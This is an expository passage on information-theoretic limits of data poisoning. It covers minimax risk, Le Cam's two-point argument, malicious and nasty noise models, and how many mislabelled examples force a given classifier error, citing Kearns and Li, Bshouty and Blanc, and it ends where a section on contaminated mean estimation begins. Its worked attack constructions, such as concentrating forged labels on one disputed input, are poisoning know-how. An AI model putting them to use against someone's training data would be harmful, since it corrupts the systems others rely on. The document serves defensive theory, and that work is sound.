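# How much poisoned training data any learner can tolerate: information-theoretic limits

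## Poisoned data, minimax risk and the two-point argument

Data poisoning is the addition, removal or alteration of training data to harm what a machine-learning system learns. An attacker may want the system to perform badly overall, to get one chosen case wrong, or to carry a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger. Much of the research consists of attacks that break known defences and defences that stop known attacks, which doesn't show what the best possible attack or defence could achieve. A separate body of theory, older than most of the attacks, assumes a limit on the attacker, such as control of 5% of the training examples, and derives the error that no learner can avoid, whatever its algorithm or computing power.

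Statisticians trace the theory to Peter Huber, who in 1964 studied how to estimate a quantity when a small share of the measurements comes from an arbitrary source. In computer science, it began with Leslie Valiant, who proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) extended his algorithms so that they provably tolerate a certain rate of errors in the examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, quote his suggestion that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates" and partly support it by proving limits on the error rate that any algorithm can tolerate.

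### Learner, attacker, loss

In this theory, a learner is any rule that turns a training set into an estimate or a predictor. The rule can be slow or randomized, and it need not have been written as a program. The truth θ is the unknown fact the learner should recover, such as the bias of a coin, the average height in a population, or the rule that separates spam from ordinary mail. Each θ comes with a distribution P, and the clean training examples are independent draws from P. The attacker, who controls a fraction η of the training data (the poisoned fraction), changes the data within the budget. The learner turns the result into an answer θ̂, and a loss d(θ̂, θ) measures how far the answer is from the truth.

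In classification, the loss is an error rate. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the standard model, which goes back to Valiant (1984). Examples x come from an unknown distribution D, a target rule f labels them, and the learner returns a hypothesis h, its guess at f. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh x from D. A learner succeeds if this error is at most a target error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the small probability of failure allowed for an unlucky sample. Poisoning affects only the training set, so the error of h is still measured on clean data.

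One more quantity measures how hard two distributions are to tell apart. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.45 and one that lands heads with probability 0.55 are at distance 0.10. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, give an equivalent description that explains why the distance appears throughout the study of poisoning. If each draw from P is paired with a draw from Q so that the two match as often as possible, the total variation distance is the probability that they differ. An attacker who wants draws from P to pass for draws from Q must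 therefore alter at least that share of them on average, and need not alter more.

### Minimax risk

With these pieces the opening question becomes a formula. Write 𝒜(η) for the set of attacks that the budget permits, and S for the training set after an attack A has done its work. The minimax risk is

$$\mathfrak{M}(\eta)=\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \sup_{A\in\mathcal{A}(\eta)}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(\hat\theta(S),\theta)\,\big]$$

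In words: fix a learner. Search through all truths and all permitted attacks for the combination that hurts this learner most, and write down its average loss. Do the same for every other learner. The minimax risk is the smallest number on the list. ("Infimum" and "supremum" mean smallest and largest, with allowance for values that one can approach without reaching.)

The order of the three operations matters because the attacker moves second. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, use this form of the risk for estimating the centre of a bell-shaped distribution. Their attacker knows the true centre and the estimator, and may inspect the clean data. The learner also has advantages, since the estimator may depend on the exact number of poisoned samples and on the noise level. A real defender seldom knows how many samples are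 poisoned. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, point out that nobody can estimate the contaminated share from the data when the contaminating distribution is unspecified.

Theorists call a lower bound on this quantity independent of the algorithm because the infimum runs over every function from training sets to answers. These functions include neural networks with or without a data filter, procedures that no computer could finish, and defences that nobody has invented yet.

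Xu, Bello and Honorio (2020), in *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications*, describe their limits as holding "without assuming a particular adversary". The proof of a limit must still exhibit an attack to show that the damage is possible, but it need not assume that real attackers behave that way. The bound then holds for every class of attackers that contains the exhibited one, because a supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller. For example, a bound for an attacker who can only add examples also holds for one who can delete them as well. Guarantees for defences carry over in the opposite direction, so a defence that withstands the stronger attacker also withstands the weaker one. Testing a defence on three known attacks does not guarantee that it will withstand a fourth.

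### The two-point argument

Most proofs of such limits use the same short argument. Suppose that two possible truths, θ₁ and θ₂, are a distance Δ apart, and that the attacker has a permitted attack for each, chosen so that the poisoned training set has the same distribution Q in both cases. Then every learner has an expected error of at least Δ/2 under at least one of the two truths.

The proof goes as follows. The learner's answer depends on the training set and perhaps on some coin tosses of its own. Both have the same distribution under either truth, so the answer does as well. For any particular answer θ̂, the triangle inequality gives

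$$\Delta\ \le\ d(\hat\theta,\theta_1)+d(\hat\theta,\theta_2)$$

since going from θ₁ to θ₂ by way of θ̂ cannot be shorter than going directly. Now average both sides over Q and over the learner's own coin tosses. The first term on the right becomes the learner's risk when θ₁ is true, and the second its risk when θ₂ is true. The two risks add up to at least Δ, so they cannot both be below Δ/2. The sample size appears nowhere in the argument, and neither does anything about the learner. When the loss is the square of the distance, as in much of statistics, the same steps give Δ²/4.

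Statisticians know the method by the name of Lucien Le Cam. Kearns and Li used a version for classification and called it the method of induced distributions. Xu and colleagues prove a version with Δ/4 in place of Δ/2. They first convert the learner's estimate into a vote for whichever truth lies nearer, and this step costs a factor of two, which the direct sum above avoids. Their version does cover forgeries that are less than perfect, and the direct sum can be extended to those as well. If the poisoned training sets have distributions Q₁ and Q₂ that merely overlap, apply the triangle inequality on the part they share, and the result is

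$$\max(R_1,R_2)\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(Q_1,Q_2)\big)$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the two risks. An attacker who brings the two distributions to within 0.2 of each other still costs the learner 0.4Δ. Peng and Neykov rely on this slack: in one half of their lower bound the attacks only bring the distance below one half, which is enough.

The lower bound of Δ/2 doesn't hold only when the world picks the truth that suits the attacker. The two risks sum to at least Δ, so the average loss is still at least Δ/2 when a fair coin picks the truth. Prior knowledge can weaken the bound. If one truth is nine times as likely as the other, the argument guarantees an average loss of only Δ/10, and a learner that always guesses the likelier truth has exactly that average loss. A defender can therefore reduce the loss that poisoning forces by knowing more before seeing the data, but not by processing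 the same data better.

### A coin that always looks fair

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.45 or 0.55, and a learner must work out which from a record of tosses. An attacker can shift the recorded frequency of heads by 0.05. If the coin favours tails, the attacker turns each recorded tail into a head with probability 1/11. Tails come up with probability 0.55, so this alters 5% of the tosses on average and raises the probability of a recorded head from 0.45 to 0.50. If the coin favours heads, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the record is a sequence of independent fair tosses.

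In 10,000 clean tosses, the first coin gives about 4,500 heads and the second about 5,500, with a standard deviation of about 50, so they are easy to tell apart. After the attack, both give about 5,000. More tosses would not help, because the two poisoned records have the same distribution at any length. A learner that has to name the coin can therefore do no better than guess. Here Δ is 0.10, so every learner has an error of at least 0.05 on at least one of the coins. Answering 0.50 gives an error of exactly 0.05 on both, which is the smallest worst-case error possible.

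The attacker must know which coin is in play, but can find out by counting heads if it sees a long clean record. The share of the data it must control depends on which tosses it may change. The scheme above edits only tails, which requires a free choice of tosses. Under malicious noise, the model that descends from Valiant's paper, chance selects each toss with probability η and the attacker may overwrite only the selected ones. If the attacker always writes "heads", it changes nothing when a selected toss was already heads. To bring the coin from 0.45 to 0.50, it needs (1 − η) × 0.45 + η = 0.50, which gives η = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The same deception requires control of 5% of the data under the first set of rules and 9.1% under the second, so a figure for "tolerable poisoning" means little unless the attacker's powers are specified.

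### Error floors and slower rates

Poisoning can hurt a learner in two ways. It can leave an error floor, the part of the minimax risk that remains however much data the learner collects, or it can only slow learning, so that the learner needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

If the coin can have any bias and the learner reports the share of heads, the sampling error is about 0.5/√n for n tosses, which is 0.05 at 100 tosses and 0.005 at 10,000. The attacker can add another 0.05, which does not shrink as n grows. By 10,000 tosses the attacker accounts for nearly all of the possible error, so further tosses barely reduce it.

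If the attacker can shift the rate of heads by only 0.04, the two coins with biases 0.45 and 0.55 produce records with rates of 0.49 and 0.51. Because these rates still differ, a learner can tell the coins apart with enough data. About 400 clean tosses would separate them fairly reliably (two standard deviations either side of the midpoint), while the poisoned record needs about 10,000, or 25 times as many. But a learner who must estimate an arbitrary bias cannot guarantee an error below 0.04 with any amount of data, because the same attacker can make coins with biases 0.46 and 0.54 both look fair. Whether an attack leaves such an error floor can therefore depend on the question as well as on the attacker's budget.

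Random label errors slow learning. Blanc and colleagues note that if each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy given enough data. When an adversary chooses the errors, however, η is essentially a lower bound on every learner's error. A system's ability to cope with random mislabelling is therefore weak evidence that it can cope with deliberate poisoning at the same rate.

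Chen and colleagues show that when a fixed share η of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution, the minimax risk for a wide range of problems is, up to constant factors, the larger of two terms. The first is the risk on clean data, which falls as the sample grows, and the second is a contamination term, which does not. When η is below a certain threshold, poisoning adds almost nothing to the risk because sampling error is much larger. That threshold shrinks as the sample grows, so a poisoned fraction that is harmless in a small study may dominate the error in a large one.

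Peng and Neykov express both kinds of harm in a single formula. With k poisoned observations out of N, the term that falls with more data behaves as if the learner had only N − 2k clean observations, roughly because each forged observation can cancel a genuine one. Out of 1,000 observations, 100 forgeries leave an effective sample of 800, and 400 forgeries leave 200. The other term is the floor. It depends on the noise level, and on N only through the fraction k/N, so more data doesn't lower it if that fraction stays the same. When more than half the observations are poisoned, two truths can yield the same data however far apart they are, so the two-point argument allows an error of any size.

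### How rich the class is, and whether it contains the truth

For classification, limits also depend on the set, or class, of classifiers under consideration. The usual measure of a class's richness is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that pick a cut-off on a line and call everything to the right of it positive can give a single point either label. With two points, no cut-off makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so d = 1. Intervals that are positive inside and negative outside can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. With no limit on computing time, a class is learnable from clean data in Valiant's sense exactly when d is finite.

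Theorists also distinguish two settings by what the learner may assume. In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class is perfect, as in Servedio's account, which assumes that the target rule f belongs to the class. In the agnostic setting, even the best classifier in the class may often be wrong, so the fair measure is excess error, the learner's error minus that classifier's error.

Under malicious noise in the realizable setting, a larger d means that the learner needs more examples, but the error floor remains of order η. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order √(dη) on the excess error when the attacker targets a single test point, so in that case the floor also grows with d.

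### Limits on information and limits on computation

The two-point argument shows that the poisoned data lack information the learner needs, so a faster computer cannot help. With a computational limit, the data do contain the answer, but no fast algorithm can extract it. "Fast" here means polynomial time, a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

Kearns and Li define both the largest error rate that any algorithm can tolerate and the largest that a polynomial-time algorithm can tolerate. For some classes the two rates coincide. For monomials, which are rules of the form "this feature is present and that one is absent", they give a reason to expect a gap. A polynomial-time algorithm that tolerated nearly as much error as the information limit allows, and output a monomial, would also yield a better approximation method for set cover, a much-studied optimisation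 problem, than any known at the time.

How wide can the gap be? Blanc and colleagues compare malicious noise with nasty noise, in which the attacker sees the whole clean sample and picks which examples to replace. Without limits on running time the two models hardly differ. A brute-force search for the classifier that agrees with the most training examples brings the error down to order η in both, for any class of finite VC dimension. For fast algorithms the answer depends on whether the distribution of examples is fixed in advance. If the learner must cope with every distribution, the models remain essentially equivalent. If the examples are uniformly distributed, they can come apart by any factor. Choose a ratio of 100: there is a class that a fast algorithm learns to high accuracy at some malicious rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy at a nasty rate of η/100. (The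 proof assumes that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, as cryptographers generally believe.)

Blanc and colleagues' construction hides a secret key in the labels of some of the examples. A malicious attacker can contradict a genuine example but cannot remove it, so the learner can tell which parts of the key are in doubt and recover them with an error-correcting code. A nasty attacker can overwrite the genuine examples without leaving a trace. They acknowledge that the class is artificial and leave open whether natural classes behave this way. For a defender, an information limit is still a lower bound on every learner's error, but a learner that has to finish in reasonable time may face a higher one.

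The attacker's computing power also matters. Kearns and Li allow an adversary with unbounded resources, so a limit proved with such an adversary might overstate the danger from people with ordinary machines. The attack used in each proof shows how much computing power is enough. The coin attacker needed little, because it only had to change one tail in eleven.

### Five kinds of attacker

Definitions of the attacker differ in who chooses the examples to corrupt, whether the attacker can remove genuine examples, and how much the attacker sees before acting. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced an attacker who can freely choose which examples to corrupt. Xu and colleagues instead limit the attacker's changes in total variation distance, and Blanc and colleagues use the same limit, which they call TV noise.

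| Attacker | Power over the training data | Origin or source |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Chance selects each example with probability η; the attacker replaces the selected ones at will | Valiant, 1985 |
| Nasty noise | The attacker sees the whole clean sample and chooses which η share to replace | Bshouty and colleagues, 2002 |
| Huber contamination | Examples come from a mixture: 1 − η of the true distribution, η of an arbitrary one | Huber, 1964 |
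| Total variation budget | Examples come from any distribution within distance η of the true one | Xu and colleagues, 2020 |
| Targeted poisoning | The attacker knows the test point, changes at most an η share, and wants only that prediction to be wrong | *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, 2025 |

Limits for some of these attackers carry over to stronger ones. A Huber mixture lies within total variation distance η of the true distribution, so every limit for Huber contamination also holds for the total variation budget. Nasty noise is at least as hard on the learner as malicious noise at the same rate, so limits for malicious noise also hold for nasty noise. The stronger attackers get most of their advantage from deletion. They can also remove genuine examples of their choice, while the malicious and Huber attackers can in effect only add bad examples to a genuine sample. Targeted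 poisoning aims to make the learner fail on one input that the attacker picked. The learner can fail there even if its average error is low, so a limit on average error does not determine the error on that input.

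## Learning a classifier when some examples are malicious

Under malicious noise, an attacker can replace a random fraction η of the training examples with anything they choose. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). Their method of induced distributions applies the two-point argument to labelled examples instead of coin tosses.

### One input with two labels

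Let c₁ and c₂ be two classifiers that agree on every input except x\*, which c₁ labels positive and c₂ labels negative. Suppose that x\* comes up with probability p. Whenever chance gives the attacker an example to overwrite, the attacker writes x\* with the wrong label. The learner then receives x\* with these probabilities:

| Training example | If c₁ is true | If c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| x\*, positive | (1 − η)p | η |
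| x\*, negative | η | (1 − η)p |

The two columns are identical when (1 − η)p = η, which means

$$p=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

All other examples are equally likely under both rules, so the training set now carries no information about which rule is true. Whatever label the learner's predictor gives x\* is wrong under one of the rules, and under that rule the predictor's error is at least p. Setting p = ε and solving for η gives the limit ε/(1 + ε).

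For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or one example in 21 (about 4.76%). In a training set of 2,100 examples, the attacker writes about 100. Of the 2,000 genuine examples, 5% are copies of x\*, so x\* appears about 100 times with a positive label and 100 times with a negative one. With 10% noise, the same calculation gives p = 0.1/0.9, and every learner has an error of at least 11.1% in the worst case. An attacker who controls more examples than the forgery needs can make the rest honest.

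In Kearns and Li's model, the learner draws positive and negative examples from separate sources and has to be accurate on both. Their proof therefore uses two inputs, u and w, where c₁ accepts u and rejects w, and c₂ does the opposite. If c₁ is the true rule, u makes up a share ε of the genuine positives and w a share ε of the genuine negatives. The attacker adds w to the positive source and u to the negative source. If c₂ is the true rule, u and w swap roles. The arithmetic and the limit are the same as with a single source. The class only has to contain two rules that each accept an input the other rejects, and that agree on at least one positive and one negative input.

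Random label errors do much less damage at the same rate because they are spread across inputs. If 4.76% of the labels in the set of 2,100 are flipped at random, x\* appears about 105 times with about 5 wrong labels, and a majority vote recovers the right one. A malicious attacker puts every corrupted example on x\*, so 4.76% of the training set makes up half of the examples of x\*.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) point out that the proof depends on wrong labels and on a carefully chosen distribution of inputs. Choosing the distribution is legitimate when a learner must work for every distribution, as in Valiant's model, but a particular data set may contain no input like x\*. A defender could also detect the wrong labels by looking for inputs that, like x\*, appear many times with both labels, and one trusted label for x\* would show which is correct. The limit holds for learners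 that have only the poisoned training set.

Learners that see only positive or only negative examples are much easier to defeat. Kearns and Li consider rules that each exclude one of t special inputs and accept the others. When the learner receives only positive examples, the attacker adds the excluded input about as often as each of the genuine ones appears. All t inputs then look alike, so the learner cannot tell which one to exclude. Because the attacker has to imitate only one input out of t, few malicious examples are needed, and the tolerable noise rate is below ε/(t − 1). For monomials over 50 features and a target error of 5%, that is about 0.1%. The limit again holds for any amount of data and computing time. Adding negative examples can remove this weakness. For symmetric functions, which depend only on how many of n features are present, the tolerable noise rate rises from order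 ε/n with one kind of example to order ε with both.

### The classifier with the fewest disagreements

With unlimited computing time, a simple strategy reaches the limit: try every classifier in the class and return the one that disagrees with the fewest training examples. In a large sample, the true rule disagrees with at most a share η, since only overwritten examples can contradict it. The classifier that the learner returns can do no worse. If its true error is e, it disagrees with a share e of the genuine examples, which make up 1 − η of the sample. Hence

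$$(1-\eta)\,e\le\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\le\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The attack on x\* forces this same error, so neither the learner nor the attacker can improve on it as long as the predictor gives each input a fixed label. The learner also doesn't need to know η.

Kearns and Li work out a version for finite samples, at the price of a smaller noise rate. Suppose that η is below ε/4. The true rule will then, with high probability, disagree with less than ε/2 of the sample. A classifier whose error is ε or more disagrees with each example with probability at least 3ε/4. A cut-off at ε/2 therefore separates good classifiers from bad ones, provided that the sample is large enough for no bad classifier to look good by luck. For a finite class of |H| classifiers, it is enough to draw

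$$m\ \ge\ \frac{24}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples from each source, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, monomials over 20 features, because each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored. With ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 13,000 examples. For 100 features it gives about 55,000, which is still manageable, but the number of monomials to try has grown to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The training set contains enough information in both cases, and only the exhaustive search becomes hopeless.

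Some classes, such as symmetric functions, don't need the search. Kearns and Li's algorithm for symmetric functions groups the examples by the number of features present and takes a majority vote within each group. It runs in polynomial time and tolerates noise of order ε, the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

### Sample sizes near the limit

Just below the limit, a learner can still succeed but may need a great many examples. Let Δ be the distance to the limit, so that η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ. In the attack on x\* with p = ε, the share of all examples that show x\* with the right label exceeds the share that show it with the wrong label by about Δ. In n examples, this gives the right label a lead of about nΔ. Because x\* makes up a share of order ε of the data, the difference between the two counts varies by roughly √(nε) by chance. The learner can distinguish the lead from this variation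 only when nΔ exceeds √(nε), which requires n to be of order ε/Δ².

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999), in *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise*, studied how the required sample grows as Δ shrinks. Their earlier conference paper, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, gives a lower bound of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^{2}}+\frac{d}{\Delta}$$

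for every class of VC dimension d. They also found that choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements needs order dε/Δ² examples. That strategy reaches the best possible error but is wasteful with data.

For a target error of 5% and d = 10, the limit on the noise rate is about 4.76%. If the noise rate is one percentage point below that limit, the lower bound is 1,500 examples and the fewest-disagreements strategy needs 5,000, ignoring constant factors. At a tenth of a percentage point below, these figures rise to 60,000 and 500,000. A training set of ordinary size therefore gives little assurance to a defender who knows only that the noise rate is just under 4.76%.

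Gentile and Helmbold (1998) derive lower bounds on sample size by measuring information. To meet its target, a learner must gain a certain amount of information about the true rule, and each noisy example can provide only a limited amount. Dividing the information needed by the most that one example can provide gives a minimum sample size.

### Predictors that toss a coin

The limit of ε/(1 + ε) assumes that the predictor always gives x\* the same label. Suppose instead that it tosses a fair coin each time it meets x\*. Whichever rule is true, it is wrong half of the time, so its error is p/2. To force an error of ε, the attacker must now find an x\* with probability 2ε, and the limit becomes

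$$\eta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 5%, the limit rises from 4.76% to 9.09%. With 10% noise, the error floor falls from 11.1% to 5.6%. The learner must toss the coin again for every prediction. If it tosses once during training and always gives x\* the resulting label, its average error is the same, but half of the time it returns a predictor that is wrong on every copy of x\*.

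Kearns and Li wrote that all their results also hold for randomized hypotheses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the ε/(1 + ε) bound on the noise rate does not, and that the limit for randomized hypotheses is 2ε/(1 + 2ε). They also gave a general algorithm with randomized predictors that tolerates a noise rate slightly above ε/(1 + ε) using order d/ε examples, as in learning without noise. Close to the new limit, the sample size again grows as dε/Δ², where Δ is now the gap between the noise rate and 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

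Earlier work left open how to reach the new floor of ½·η/(1 − η) with a reasonable amount of data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes how a learner could already approach the floor with a sample larger than the whole set of possible inputs, partly by memorizing labels. With a sample proportional to d, the best known error was 6/7 of η/(1 − η), or 9.5% when η is 10%, and no efficient implementation seemed available. Blanc's learner gets within α of the floor using on the order of d/α² examples. It is fast whenever there is a fast way to find the classifier in the class that best fits a given data set.

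The learner looks for a predictor such that, for every classifier c in the class, the expected number of mistakes on examples that fit c is at most half the number of examples that don't. The true rule is one of these classifiers, and the examples that don't fit it must come from the attacker, so they make up at most a share η of the sample. The predictor's expected mistakes on genuine examples therefore amount to at most η/2 of the sample. Genuine examples make up 1 − η of the sample, so dividing gives an error of at most ½·η/(1 − η). When x\* appears 100 times under each label, a fair coin exactly meets this limit, because for either rule it makes 50 mistakes on average on the 100 copies that fit.

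Blanc proves that such a predictor always exists using the minimax theorem from game theory, which lets him choose the predictor after seeing how an opponent would weight the candidate rules. He needs mixtures of majority votes among up to seven classifiers. Picking a classifier at random from the class itself isn't always enough, even when d = 1.

The harsher floor of η/(1 − η) depends on inputs that recur often. If the disputed region instead consists of many rare inputs, a predictor can label a random half of them positive and the other half negative. It is then wrong on about half of the region under either rule, without any randomness at prediction time. Blanc proves that this conversion from probabilities to fixed labels works in general when no single input is common. For a common input, such as an identical e-mail that reaches thousands of people, a probability of one half only expresses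 ignorance, and someone who must deliver or block the e-mail will still be wrong half of the time.

### An attacker who chooses which examples to spoil

Kearns and Li remarked that their results extend to a stronger adversary who can modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any way. Bshouty and colleagues studied this adversary directly, calling its attack nasty noise. For a predictor that assigns each input a fixed label, the error floor rises from η/(1 − η) to 2η, so 10% noise forces an error of at least 20%.

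The attack again uses one disputed input x\*, which now has probability 2η. The attacker sees the clean sample and reverses the label on half of the copies of x\*, which uses up the budget η. The two labels are then equally common whichever rule is true. Any fixed label for x\* is wrong under one of the rules, and under that rule it gives an error of 2η.

A nasty attacker, who chooses which examples to replace, can do more damage than a malicious attacker, who gets random ones, because each chosen replacement can remove a correct label as well as add a wrong one. Suppose there are 2,000 examples, a budget of η = 10%, and 400 correctly labeled copies of x\*. The nasty attacker can change the labels on 200 of those copies, leaving 200 correct labels and 200 wrong ones. A malicious attacker with the same budget gets 200 places at random, most of which held examples unrelated to x\*. The 200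 forgeries therefore remove few correct labels and can balance only about 200 genuine copies. As a result, the disputed input can have a probability of 20% under nasty noise but only 11.1% under malicious noise. The ratio is 2(1 − η), which is close to two when η is small.

The classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples also matches this floor. The true rule disagrees with at most a share η of the poisoned sample, so the chosen classifier does too. Since the poisoned and clean samples differ in at most a share η of their examples, the chosen classifier disagrees with at most a share 2η of the clean sample. With enough data, its true error is close to 2η or lower. Finding this classifier may again take too long, but Bshouty and colleagues also show that a fairly wide family of classes has efficient learners that withstand nasty noise.

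The attack on x\* changes only labels, so an attacker who can mislabel chosen examples, such as a dishonest annotator, can force an error of 2η on a predictor with fixed labels. Held-out data from the same annotator would not reveal the problem. In the example above, 10% of the test labels would also be wrong, and a predictor that always calls x\* positive would have a test error of 10% whether its true error is zero or 20%.

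Predictors that answer with probabilities also do better against nasty noise, though how much better depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. Blanc settled the exact floors, which had been open since Bshouty and colleagues introduced the model:

| Attacker | Floor with fixed labels | Floor with probabilities | At 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) | 11.1% and 5.6% |
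| Nasty noise, unknown distribution of inputs | 2η | 3η/2 | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of inputs | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |
| Nasty noise, labels only | 2η | η | 20% and 10% |

A small example shows where the figure of 3η/2 can come from. Let x\* have probability η, and let there also be a long list of other inputs. The true rule labels only one of these, z, positive, and z also has probability η. The attacker relabels a few copies of z as negative, so that z looks like every other input on the list, and replaces the rest with copies of x\* that carry the wrong label. Now x\* appears in the training data with both labels equally often, so guessing its label at random gives an expected error of η/2. The data give no reason to label z positive, and labeling it negative adds a further η.

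A learner that knows the distribution of inputs would detect that z had almost vanished. Blanc's learner for this case estimates, for each candidate rule, how many changes the attacker must have made if that rule were true. It counts the examples that contradict the rule, plus any excess of inputs in some region over what the known distribution predicts. It then looks for one predictor whose error against each candidate is no larger than that candidate's count. Instead of a full description of the distribution, the learner can use a sample of clean, unlabelled inputs somewhat larger than the labelled training set. A defender who can collect inputs from a trusted source but has to buy labels from an untrusted one can therefore lower the floor from 15% to 10% at this noise rate. Blanc leaves finding a fast algorithm for this learner as an open problem.

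With fixed labels, the fewest-disagreements strategy is optimal against all the attackers in the table. Blanc proves that with probabilities, no single algorithm can be optimal both against malicious noise and against an attacker who changes only labels. A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect can still use Blanc's learner for malicious noise, whose error stays within 3η/2 in every row.

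### Fast learners and deleted examples

For learners with unlimited time, the choice between malicious and nasty noise changes the error floor by a factor of two or three. For fast learners that have to cope with every distribution of inputs, Blanc and colleagues, in the version of their paper revised in February 2026, show what the equivalence of the two models costs. They convert a fast learner with error τ under malicious noise into a fast learner whose error under nasty noise, at the same rate η, is about

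$$\tau(1-\eta)+\eta$$

The conversion treats deletion as a change in the distribution of inputs. A nasty attacker in effect removes a share η of the genuine examples and adds the same share of false ones. The surviving examples are still correctly labelled but follow a different distribution. A learner that works for every distribution also works for this one, with the added examples acting as ordinary malicious noise. It therefore has error τ on the inputs the attacker spared, and may be wrong on all the removed inputs, which make up at most a share η. Its total error is then at most η + (1 − η)τ. Setting τ to the malicious floor, η/(1 − η), gives 2η, the nasty floor for fixed labels. Setting it to half that floor gives 3η/2. Blanc's later results imply that nobody can improve the conversion in general.

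This argument covers an oblivious attacker, who settles on a corrupted distribution before the learner draws any data. Nasty noise allows an adaptive attacker, who can look at the actual sample first. An adaptive attacker can exploit accidents of the sample, such as a rare input that appears only once, but Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant proved in 2025 that this advantage is limited. Blanc and colleagues report that any learner that withstands the oblivious attacker can be turned into one that withstands the adaptive attacker, with sample size and running time growing by at most a polynomial factor.

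Keeping the training set secret therefore doesn't change which noise rates a learner can tolerate in principle. Secrecy may still matter in practice, because a polynomial increase in sample size can be large and many defenders cannot collect more data. The original conversion also made the required sample size grow polynomially, rather than logarithmically as is usual, as the permitted failure probability shrank.

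Blanc and colleagues removed that drawback with a method that makes a learner more reliable under nasty noise. With clean data, the standard method is to split the data into several parts, train on each separately, and use one last part to pick the best result. This can fail under nasty noise because the attacker sees all the parts and can coordinate changes across them. The separate runs then aren't independent of each other, and the last part isn't independent of the classifiers it is used to judge. Validation sets drawn from the same poisoned pool as the training data can be unreliable for the same reason. The method of Blanc and colleagues instead generates many candidate classifiers whose average error is as reliable as if the runs had been independent.

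The equivalence also gives nasty-noise versions of techniques that had been proved only for malicious noise, including one from Kearns and Li. If a learner needs 1,000 clean examples and the noise rate is 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 contains five bad examples on average, but about one sample in 150 contains none. One can therefore run the learner on many fresh samples and use further examples to find a run that went well. In general, this lets a learner that needs s clean examples tolerate noise of order (ln s)/s, where a single run would need a rate well below 1/s. The argument fails under nasty noise, because a sample without false examples may still lack genuine ones that the attacker deleted. Blanc and colleagues' conversion still gives an analogous guarantee for learners that work with every distribution.

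### A known distribution and contradictory examples

The equivalence fails when the learner has a guarantee for only one distribution of inputs, because deleting examples produces a different distribution. In this setting, the hidden-key construction separates the two models by any factor, if one-way functions exist. The construction writes the key in a code whose codewords all contain very few 1s. A nasty attacker can therefore change every 1 to a 0 by altering few examples, and the learner sees only 0s, whatever the key was. A malicious attacker can only contradict genuine examples, which shows the learner which digits are in doubt.

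The labels of the remaining inputs come from a function that looks random to any fast algorithm without the key, so no such algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy. A learner with unlimited time could check every possible key against those labels. The gap therefore comes only from limited computation, and the floors in the table are still the information-theoretic limits.

Many ordinary algorithms cannot exploit contradictions in the way this proof requires. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if adding the same input twice, once with each label, never changes its output. An algorithm that uses the data only to compute averages of some quantity times the label, with labels written as +1 and −1, ignores them because the two examples cancel. For such algorithms, the gap between malicious and nasty noise shrinks to a factor of two, even when the distribution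 is fixed. If one of them learns a class at a malicious rate of 10%, some fast learner can learn the same class at any nasty rate below 5%.

The factor of two comes from the extra unit of budget a malicious attacker needs to delete a genuine example. A nasty attacker can replace a genuine example with a false one using one unit. Against an algorithm that ignores contradictions, a malicious attacker can achieve the same effect with two units, one for a copy of the genuine example with the opposite label, which cancels it, and one for the false example. A malicious attacker can therefore do anything that a nasty attacker with half the budget can do. Blanc and colleagues show that no better factor holds in general, again assuming one-way functions exist.

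An algorithm that cancels pairs of contradictory examples discards useful evidence. If the same input appears with both labels and the true rule gives it only one, at least one of the two examples is false. In the construction with the hidden key, a learner that uses this evidence tolerates far more malicious noise than any learner that ignores it. Whether the same is true for any class that arises naturally is an open question.

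## Estimating an average from contaminated data

An attacker who wants to mislead a classifier can concentrate on one disputed input. An average offers no such target, because every measurement contributes to it, yet the share η/(1 − η) that limits classifiers also limits how well anyone can estimate an average. Most of the theory uses the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which each of n observations is an independent draw from the mixture

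$$(1-\eta)\,P_\theta+\eta\,Q$$

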